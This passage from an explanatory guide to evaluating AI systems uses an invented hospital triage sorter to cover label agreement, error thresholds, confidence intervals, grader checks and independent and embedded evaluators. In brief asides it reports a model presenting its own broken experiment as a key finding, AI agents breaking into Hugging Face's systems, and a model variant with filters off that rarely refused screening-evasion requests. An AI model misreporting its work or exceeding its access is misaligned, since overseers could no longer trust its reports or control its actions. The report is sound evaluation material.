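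κ = (0.988 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.79.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.79 counts as "substantial". But the hospital cares most about urgent messages, and of the 36 messages that at least one nurse called urgent, the nurses agreed on only 24, or two-thirds.

The 12 disputed messages limit how precisely anyone can interpret a later score. If the technical team treats the first nurse's labels as the right answers, then the second nurse missed 6 of 30 urgent messages, or 20%, and a sorter that copied her perfectly would have the same miss rate. A sorter that catches the 24 messages both nurses marked urgent and none of the disputed ones has a miss rate of zero if none of the 12 is urgent and 33% if all of them are. More testing can't narrow that range until someone decides which of the 12 are urgent.

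The nurses should therefore go through the cases they disagreed on together and compare reasons. At the invented hospital, the six that only the first nurse marked urgent are all about slight fevers after surgery. Her threshold was 37.5°C, and her colleague's was 38°C. Four of the six that only the second nurse marked urgent are from patients about to run out of insulin or epilepsy tablets. The first nurse had taken these for ordinary repeat prescription requests. In the other two, patients say only that they don't feel right.

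These need different remedies. The chief nurse can settle the fevers by choosing a temperature, say 38°C, or 37.5°C for patients with weakened immune systems, which makes two of the six urgent. The criteria don't cover the four messages about medicines, so she adds a rule that makes them urgent. Rewording the criteria won't show what is wrong with a patient who doesn't feel right, so she decides that such messages count as urgent until a nurse has phoned. The final labels mark 32 messages as urgent. The first nurse missed six of these, and the second missed two.

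Agreement between the nurses also doesn't prove that they are right. The 964 messages that both nurses called routine may include some that both misread. The hospital can look for these by checking what happened to the patients afterwards. If a patient went into intensive care two days after asking about an appointment, someone should read that message again.

A nurse who did not help write the criteria should then apply the revised version to new messages, because people can agree on the wording of a criterion but interpret it differently, and discussion might not reveal the difference. In the study of criteria drift, all nine programmers had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to leave out "Nike" if the tweet had "#Nike", while another wanted it to keep "Nike" and drop the symbol. The software gave both the same automatic check for the symbol, which matched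 only one programmer's grades.

### One expert or a panel

The hospital could avoid disagreement by having the chief nurse label everything. At two minutes a message, 1,000 messages would take her about 33 hours. Her labels would probably be more consistent than a group's, and everyone would know whom to ask about a strange message. But the sorter's score would then measure how well it agrees with her, even where she is wrong, and nobody would find out that 12 of the messages were debatable.

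A panel can correct individual mistakes. If each of three nurses independently missed 10% of urgent messages, a majority vote would miss only 2.8%, because at least two of them would have to miss the same message (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). Real nurses are unlikely to do so well, since a vague message tends to mislead all of them. A vote can also overrule the one person who knows better. Two nurses may see a request for epilepsy tablets as routine while a third, who used to work on a neurology ward, knows that a few missed doses can bring on a seizure. The panel should hear her reasons before it votes.

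Having three nurses read every message would take 100 hours. That falls to about 70 hours if two nurses read everything and a third reads only the messages they disagree on and a sample of perhaps 100 they agree on. The nurses should work in short sessions, because one expert in the chatbot study could get through only two or three simulated conversations at a time before they became repetitive.

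The nurses will still disagree about some messages after discussing them, and the chief nurse, who is responsible for the labels, has to decide those. She should keep a list of these messages so that the technical team can report the sorter's results on them separately. A sorter that fails only on these messages may be labeling them as the overruled nurse did. If it also fails on messages that every nurse called urgent, the problem is more serious.

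### Turning criteria into a standard

Besides choosing criteria, experts have to decide how many of them a system must satisfy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work using the standard it expects of its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. A model's score was the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work met, and the two leading models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. They add that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

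Some of the failures would be hard to notice without knowing the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A grader who checked only for a clear finding backed by data might have given it full marks.

The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. The choice of standard can matter this much because a high rank shows only that a model did better than the others. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the result may not carry over to triage, and Epoch was assessing possible replacements for its own staff, which may have made it strict. Even so, the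 hospital should not take a model's high rank as evidence that a sorter built on it is good enough for the hospital's messages.

The grading has to be accurate as well as demanding. The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators to measure how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the researchers tried AI judges instead, the judges ranked the models correctly but scored them far too high, by a factor of almost three for GPT-5.5. Such judges could help the hospital choose between two sorters, but could not show whether either is good enough, because that depends on the actual score.

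There is no universal pass mark, but *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests two ways to set one for a particular system. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and require developers to fix and retest the system until none of them appears. Where there is no obvious absolute figure, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job.

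The invented hospital can use both. The nurses list messages that the sorter must never mark routine, such as those describing chest pain with breathlessness or suicidal intent. For everything else, they can compare the sorter with the two nurses who missed 6 and 2 of the 32 urgent messages, or 19% and 6%. Those figures come from a small sample. The draft criteria also caused some of the misses, so nurses using the final version should do better.

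### Who decides how many errors to accept

The nurses know that a missed blood clot can kill within days and that a needless phone call takes ten minutes, so they can say how serious each error is. That doesn't by itself mean they should also decide how many errors are acceptable, because that decision depends on a further judgement.

A sorter of this kind usually estimates the probability p that a message is urgent, and someone has to choose the probability above which it flags the message. If M is the harm from missing an urgent message and F is the harm from a false alarm, flagging is better when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, that is, when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the sorter should flag every message with more than a 1% chance of being urgent. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 5%, so the sorter flags fewer messages and misses more urgent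 ones.

M and F fall on different people. A miss harms the patient with the clot, while false alarms take up nurses' time and delay everyone else in the queue, including other urgent patients. Clinical training helps predict these effects, but it can't settle how many people should wait an extra hour to spare one person a dangerous day. Patients have as much right to an opinion on that as nurses do, and they may have criteria that no nurse would think of.

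Nurses make such trade-offs on every shift, and their professional duties require them to put patients first, but they work within staffing levels and priorities that the hospital has set and has to answer for. Their own interests could also make the figure they prefer too lax or too strict, because false alarms add to their workload and a missed message may get them blamed.

A better objection is that nobody can completely separate the two questions. When the chief nurse chose 38°C, she accepted that some infected patients with a temperature of 37.8°C would wait, which is a decision about tolerable error. The hospital can't remove choices like this without making the criteria useless, but it can have her mark the criteria that involve a trade-off and show them to the medical director and the patient panel before anyone tests the sorter.

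The medical director also should not treat her authority over the threshold as authority over clinical facts. If the nurses warn her that the sorter handles some illness badly, she can decide to accept the risk, but she has no better grounds than they do for denying that the risk exists. Decision-owners sometimes override such warnings, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released a ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' misgivings.

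At the invented hospital, the chief nurse and the head of digital services propose that the sorter may miss at most 3% of urgent messages, or nine of the 300 in a typical week. They expect the evening skim of the routine pile to catch four in five of those, leaving about two a week that wait longer than a day. The triage nurses, the patient panel and the finance office comment on the figure, and the medical director approves it in writing before the test begins. She also limits false alarms, based on how many flagged messages the nurses can read the same day, because a sorter could otherwise meet the 3% limit by flagging every message.

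The 3% limit is ambitious, and the sorter may fail to meet it. Neither nurse met it with the draft criteria, and no set-up in the Medicaid study would have, since the most sensitive one that qualified for use with clinicians missed about 6% of hazards. The medical director could relax the limit afterwards, but she would have to explain to the board's safety committee why a number she had approved a month earlier was wrong. The hospital also needs more messages before it can apply the limit. Only 32 of the 1,000 messages the nurses labelled are urgent, so a single miss would put the sorter's miss rate at 3.1%.

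## Running the tests and having them independently checked

To apply the 3% limit, the invented hospital needs several hundred urgent messages, but only about 3 in every 100 messages are urgent. The technical team therefore asks the duty nurses to mark each message urgent or routine as they read it, using the final criteria. The nurses mark about 20,000 messages in two weeks. A second nurse rereads those marked urgent, and the chief nurse settles disagreements. The team then has 600 urgent messages that are new to the sorter. The sorter marks 12 of them as routine, a miss rate of 2.0%.

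### Choices for the technical team

The team decides how to draw the sample. Duty nurses overlook some urgent messages, and a test built only from the ones they noticed would leave out the hardest cases. So the second nurse also rereads 1,000 of the 19,400 routine messages, picked at random. If she found two urgent ones, there would probably be about 39 among all 19,400. If the sorter missed half of those as well, its miss rate would be nearly 5%. She finds none, which is reassuring, but even if there were almost 60 overlooked messages, she would still find none about one time in 20.

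The team also builds the test harness, the software that feeds messages to the sorter and records its answers. Singapore AISI advises testers to access a system as its users do, with the same tools and filters, because small differences can greatly change a score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one built for it, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents. R&D World says the second harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Both scores are real, but a buyer needs the score from a harness that matches the product on sale. If the hospital's live system cuts messages off after 500 characters, the test must do the same.

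Statistics is the team's job too. A different 600 messages would have given a somewhat different count, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval suits rare errors:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of urgent messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.02 and n = 600, this comes to (0.0232 ± 0.0117) / 1.0064, or about 1.1% to 3.5%. In a week with 300 urgent messages, the hospital should expect about six misses, but the long-run average could plausibly be from three to ten. The simplest textbook formula gives 0.9% to 3.1%, but it works badly for rare errors and would show no uncertainty if the sorter had missed none of the 600 messages.

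The estimate meets the 3% threshold, but the upper limit does not. A sorter that missed 3% of urgent messages would do this well by luck in about 9% of such tests. Testing on 1,200 urgent messages would take two more weeks of labelling and, if the miss rate stayed at 2.0%, would bring the upper limit to just under 3%. The team should commit to 1,200 messages in advance and report the result for all of them. If it checked every day and stopped as soon as the upper limit fell below 3%, it would sometimes pass a bad sorter.

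### Choices that only look technical

Leaving cases out can hide misses, even when it looks like tidying the data. Suppose the hospital had another 20 urgent messages containing only a photograph, and the team dropped them because the sorter cannot read pictures. If the live system puts such messages in the routine pile, the true count is 32 misses in 620, or 5.2%. If it sends them straight to a nurse, dropping them does no harm. The chief nurse should therefore approve every exclusion, with a count and a reason, before anyone sees the results.

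Averaging hides a bigger choice. The 12 misses might divide like this:

| Patients writing in | Urgent messages | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their first language | 540 | 6 | 1.1% | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| A second language | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 4.7% to 20% |
| Either | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% |

Counting every message equally gives 2.0%, counting the two groups equally gives 5.6%, and judging the sorter by the group it serves worst gives 10%. All three calculations are correct, but choosing among them means deciding whether good service for most patients can make up for dangerous service for a few. A statistician has no special authority on that question. The medical director has to decide it after hearing from the patient panel.

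She also has to say what she meant by her threshold. "At most 3%" could apply to the estimate or to the upper limit, and the hospital didn't specify which. If it applies to the upper limit, the hospital needs stronger evidence that the sorter meets it, and patients will spend at least two more weeks in the ordinary queue during further testing. If it applies to the estimate, the hospital can start sooner but accepts a larger chance that the sorter is worse than estimated. A careful team would have asked her which she meant before the test.

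### What the team should report

The team should report the 12 misses in 600, the interval, the results for each group, every exclusion, and the sorter's version and settings, but should not say that the sorter passed. It should also report the misses and false alarms at two or three cut-offs, so that the medical director can see how many more false alarms would come with fewer misses. The 12 missed messages belong in an appendix, with names removed, because she will learn more from reading them than from a more precise miss rate.

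The interval needs a warning beside it that it covers only chance variation in which messages arrived during those two weeks. It does not account for wrong labels, a later update to the model or a winter in which patients write about different illnesses.

AI developers often don't report even the settings they used to run a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing.

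Published figures can also change without much explanation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate, which measures made-up information, as 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that about three hours later the figure had changed to 2%, and the figure for the model's predecessor had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may be true, but someone who saw only the second version could not have known that the figures had changed. The hospital should date each version of its report and keep the old ones.

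### Checking an automated grader

The sorter gives one of two answers, so the team can score it by counting correct answers. Longer outputs are harder to score. If the product also wrote a one-line summary of each message, someone would have to judge whether each summary left out anything important. At a minute each, 20,000 summaries would take a nurse 333 hours. The team could use a second language model to grade them, but would first have to find out how far to trust its grades.

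To do that, nurses judge a random sample of summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts. In this example they read 400:

| | Nurses: bad summary | Nurses: good summary |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: bad | 30 | 18 |
| Grader: good | 10 | 342 |

The grader agrees with the nurses on 372 of 400 summaries (93%), but a grader that approved everything would agree on 90% of them. The separate results for bad and good summaries are more useful. The grader catches 75% of the bad ones (30 of 40) and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones (18 of 360).

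The team can use these two rates to correct the grader's results. If the grader rejects a share q of all the summaries, the true share of bad ones is about (q − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05). A rejection rate of 12% means that about 10% are bad. The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, so the nurses have to judge a fresh sample if the sorter, the grader or the kind of message changes. They should also judge separate sets of summaries for improving the grader's instructions and for the final check, since a grader adjusted to fit particular examples will seem more accurate on them than it is on others.

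The team should also run the grader several times on the same summaries. Singapore AISI warns that models used as judges can be inconsistent between runs and may share the biases of the system they are judging. If the same underlying model writes and grades the summaries, it may miss the same symptom in both steps.

### Whether models can replace expert reviewers

Matching expert labels is a sensible goal only if experts agree with each other, and in research they often don't. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

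Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was no higher overall, at 49%, but it was 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The hospital's nurses could easily record their confidence beside each label.

Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Some of the failure had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too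 much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Without the question, they did 17 points better, though on only 18 pairs.

*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that with a shortcut removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may just have a different philosophy of research. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score well below that would suggest that a model actually disagrees with the researchers. But with so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

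There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* commented that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also could not discuss the proposals with anyone. The benchmark measures agreement with fairly junior researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

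Triage is different, because a patient's later diagnosis can often show who was right. The hospital could reasonably let a model grade thousands of summaries once nurses have checked its grading. But it should not let a model decide whether the hospital ran the right test. That judgment is the main job of an independent reviewer, and it is much closer to what TASTE measures.

### Effective challenge

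Banks have had to check their models for longer than AI companies have. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI, but the 2011 definition of effective challenge is still a good test of a reviewer.

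The invented hospital's reviewer works at another hospital. She is competent if she knows both triage and testing, or brings a colleague who knows the one she doesn't. Her incentives are better than an employee's, though if the two hospitals review each other's systems, each has a reason to be lenient. She has influence if the medical director must answer her objections in writing before release. Without that requirement, the hospital could ignore her objections even if they were all correct.

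She should start from the messages rather than the team's report. She can recompute the 2.0%, relabel a random 100 messages without seeing the existing labels, and ask for the list of exclusions. Such repeat checks are rare in AI. In the data behind *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

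Outside review can lead to quick changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

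### The three lines model

Large organisations usually divide internal checks into three lines, as described in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2020). The people who provide a service manage its risks. Specialists in risk or quality advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and answer to the board. At the hospital, the nurses and technical team are the first line, the head of quality is the second, and the hospital's auditors are the third. The US government's memorandum M-25-21 likewise requires an independent reviewer for high-impact uses of AI.

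Everyone in all three lines has the same employer, which may compromise their independence. The head of quality may depend on the medical director for her budget, and the auditors eat lunch with the people they audit. Reporting to the board helps the auditors because executives then can't suppress a finding, but it does not help much if the board also wants the project to succeed. Internal reviewers do have a large advantage in knowing where to look. They may know, for example, that the night shift has stopped reading the routine pile, which a visitor would not learn from the test results.

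*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between AI developers and outsiders. It compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 sources published afterwards, most of them by outsiders. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative information about matters such as where training data came from, so outsiders can check such information only if developers give them access.

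### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

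Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, enough access, the freedom to publish, and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish for now.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse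 models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms differ most on publication:

| Evaluator | Approval needed to publish? | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Yes | Refuse publication |
| Second-tier evaluators at Anthropic | No | Require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | No | Require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, which METR may publicly dispute |
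| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The last row follows OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers can allow for a gap in a report if they know about it.

Critics objected mainly to the assessors' limited access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But under the terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of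 the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

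Outside reviewers may also have too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than people. Given the TASTE results, this is a serious weakness in a review, and the straightforward fix would be more time or more staff.

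### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

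The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, and employees can break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, a colleague who is unsure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to tell an evaluator less.

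The hospital in our example can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on a page of rules before the reviewer arrives. Under these rules, nurses and technical staff may tell her anything about the sorter except what identifies a patient, without getting a manager's permission or reporting the conversation. The software company's contract should give its engineers the same freedom, except for a short list of trade secrets. The reviewer should be able to say publicly when someone has used that list to refuse an answer.

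## How users and affected people reveal what the tests miss

The reviewer from another hospital can relabel the test messages and recompute the miss rate, but she works from messages the hospital collected and doesn't see what happens to patients after they send them. Suppose the medical director allows a four-week pilot in two clinics, which together receive about 2,000 messages a week, before deciding about the rest of the hospital. In the third week, a local patient group writes to tell her that three of its members sent urgent messages in Spanish and heard nothing for days.

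### Why builders miss what users notice

People often compare notes on social media about how an algorithm treats them, a practice researchers call "everyday algorithm auditing". Dai, Raji and colleagues draw on that research in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) to explain what users contribute. Users have lived experience, such as a cultural background that the builders lack, and they know the situation in which they use the system. A patient who writes "me falta el aire" knows that she is short of breath and that nobody has phoned her, while the technical team sees a message marked routine.

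Some failures also take longer to appear than a test lasts. Dai and colleagues mention Reddit users who described severe mental health crises, including "spiritual delusions", that seemed to develop over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. A test that grades one answer at a time would not detect this.

The people a system harms most may never use it. The users of the hospital's sorter are the nurses, and most patients don't know it exists. A nurse notices when a flagged message turns out to be about a parking permit, but she doesn't notice an urgent message she never opened. If the hospital asks only its nurses for feedback, it will hear mainly about false alarms, and if it responds by flagging fewer messages, it will miss more urgent ones. One of the schemes Dai and colleagues describe has a similar gap. A hospital system collects reports about an AI scribe from the clinicians who use it to write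 up consultations, but not from the patients.

### Urgent messages in Spanish

After the complaint, the technical team goes back to its 600 urgent test messages. The earlier illustration grouped the 12 misses by whether patients were writing in their first language. Suppose instead that the language of the message matters, and that the sorter missed 6 of the 60 messages in Spanish (10%) and 6 of the other 540 (1.1%). In a typical week across the whole hospital, the sorter would then miss about three of 30 urgent Spanish messages and about three of the other 270.

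The complaint also reveals a problem with the evening skim of the routine pile that no test of the sorter alone could show. The hospital expected the skim to catch four in five of the misses, but the nurses who do it can't read Spanish, so they leave Spanish messages for an interpreter who comes in on Tuesdays and Fridays.

The team should be careful with the 10%, because anyone who divides test results in enough ways will find a group that looks bad. If the team picked out groups of 60 from the 600 messages in 20 unrelated ways, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one group contained four or more of the 12 misses, even if the sorter worked equally well for everyone. A group noticed for its bad result also tends to look worse than it is, because bad luck probably contributed to the result.

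The Spanish finding is stronger than that, because the patient group named the language before anyone compared the misses by language. If language made no difference, six or more of the misses would fall among the 60 Spanish messages only about once in 2,000 tests. Still, the team should confirm the finding on fresh messages. Six misses are too few to tell whether the true miss rate is 5% or 20%, and the right remedy may depend on which it is. Those six messages will also no longer be a fair test once the software company has adjusted the sorter to catch them.

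The hospital can protect patients immediately, without waiting for the confirmation. It receives about 1,000 Spanish messages a week, and a nurse who reads Spanish could read them all in about 33 hours. She would find about 30 urgent messages a week, and the team could run the sorter on those in the background. After seven weeks, the team would have about 210 urgent messages. If the sorter missed 10% of them, its true miss rate would probably be between roughly 7% and 15%.

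Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University recommends alternating between qualitative research and measurement, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Interviews and observation help evaluators choose what to measure, and measurement shows whether a local finding holds at a larger scale.

### Ways of hearing from people

The hospital heard about the Spanish messages through a pilot and a patient group that took the trouble to write. It could use several routes, which differ in what they reveal:

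| Route | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Problems with the staff, queues and safeguards around the system | Rare failures, because few people take part for a short time |
| Advisory panel | Objections to the system's purpose and to the choice of measures | Failures that no member has experienced |
| Organised audit by users | Failures that appear when someone goes looking for them | Slow harms, and what happens after an error |
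| Complaint channel | Harms that nobody predicted | People who don't know about it, don't trust it or have given up |
| Outside researchers | Patterns across many systems or groups of people | Small local products, and anything that requires private data |

The pilot at the invented hospital covers only about 240 urgent messages, so it has about a three in five chance of missing a failure that affects one urgent message in 500. A complaint channel can stay open for years, so it is more likely to catch such a failure, but only if someone can find the relevant complaint. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face warned at the National Academies workshop that a large volume of feedback makes unusual problems harder to spot.

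Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of reports on AI models' social impacts from 0 to 3. Outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, and developers' own reports averaged 0.77. One developer told the researchers in an interview that bias was "not a priority right now". However, outsiders mostly study popular models from the United States and China, so they are unlikely to study a message sorter sold to a few dozen hospitals. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University told the workshop that researchers also need legal protection when they test commercial systems, and access to records of real use, with protection for users' privacy.

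### From single reports to evidence

A single complaint proves little, because the patient may have written to the wrong address or the nurse may have phoned while the patient was out. Dai and colleagues propose evaluating a system from many complaints, a method they call aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one system. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and takes action when certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

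One of their models is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and people discussed it as a common problem overall. Later analysis of VAERS reports indicated that the increased risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by demographic group from the start would have shown this sooner.

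They contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database.

Combined figures can also persuade people who would dismiss an anecdote. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected reports through a browser extension called RegretsReporter and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped them organise and led to legislation. Many users and drivers had already suspected these problems, but once the data was combined, companies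 could no longer treat each case as a one-off.

Suppose that the hospital asks everyone in the pilot to report slow answers. Forty patients do, and 14 of them wrote in Spanish. Patients sent 8,000 messages during the pilot, including 800 in Spanish. For each group,

reports = messages × harm rate × reporting rate,

where the reporting rate is the share of harmed patients who complain. The hospital received 1.75 reports for every 100 Spanish messages (14 / 800) and 0.36 for every 100 others (26 / 7,200), which is 4.8 times as many. This figure is the ratio of the two harm rates multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates, and the hospital knows neither.

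If patients writing in Spanish complain as readily as other patients, they are 4.8 times as likely to wait too long. If they complain half as readily, perhaps because the form is in English, the ratio is 9.7. If they complain twice as readily, perhaps because the patient group has encouraged them, it is still 2.4. So the hospital can conclude that they are worse off unless it believes they complain almost five times as readily as everyone else. With only 14 reports, though, the 4.8 is uncertain.

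Dai and colleagues describe an algorithm from their earlier work that also assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can vary. The algorithm repeats the test as reports arrive and controls the risk that repeated testing will produce a false finding.

The assumption about reporting rates may be wrong. Studies of existing schemes have found that different groups report different kinds of problem at different rates. Some people organise to flood a channel with complaints, while others stay silent because the form is too long or they have never heard of the channel. Social media adds a further bias, because complaints there spread when they are funny or shocking and when many readers have had the same experience. Complaints about a sorter that fails one in ten patients who write in Spanish are unlikely to spread widely.

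Who runs the channel also affects what happens to the reports. The software company would know when it had changed the model and could fix the sorter. But it could also define the problem narrowly, such as by treating slow answers as the hospital's fault, or keep the findings to itself. A patients' charity could go to the press or to court, but it would know little beyond the reports and might run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for checking an algorithm from outside, no longer exists.

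The hospital can change how its staff use the sorter and put pressure on the company, but it has its own reasons to play down complaints, especially since the evening skim that failed was its own safeguard. The head of quality should therefore send the patient panel a regular summary of the reports, so that managers are not the only people who see the pattern. Patients who want a nurse to reconsider their own messages need a separate, formal appeal.

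### User audits with AI assistants

In an organised audit, people try to make a system fail. The hospital could invite Spanish-speaking patients for an afternoon, ask them to describe symptoms in their own words and show them how the sorter marks each message. But beginners usually find few failures.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants could help people find failures in a shopping chatbot. In the study, 71 students, most of whom had never done such work, searched for 12 minutes with the assistants and 12 minutes without. About half started with the assistants. One assistant suggested what to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted a report. On average, the share of attempts that succeeded was 4.0% without the assistants and 14.2% with them, although 35 students found nothing with or without them.

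With help, the average student also tried more approaches, 3.3 instead of 2.5. But the group as a whole had already covered every approach and every type of failure without help. An organiser who can recruit many different people may therefore gain less from the assistants than one with only a few volunteers.

The higher success rate is hard to interpret because the students judged whether their own attempts had succeeded, with an assistant's opinion in front of them. The assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, whereas the students counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they evidently didn't accept everything it flagged. But they entered the same category of failure as the assistant in 96% of the flagged exchanges, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. One student wrote that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about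 it".

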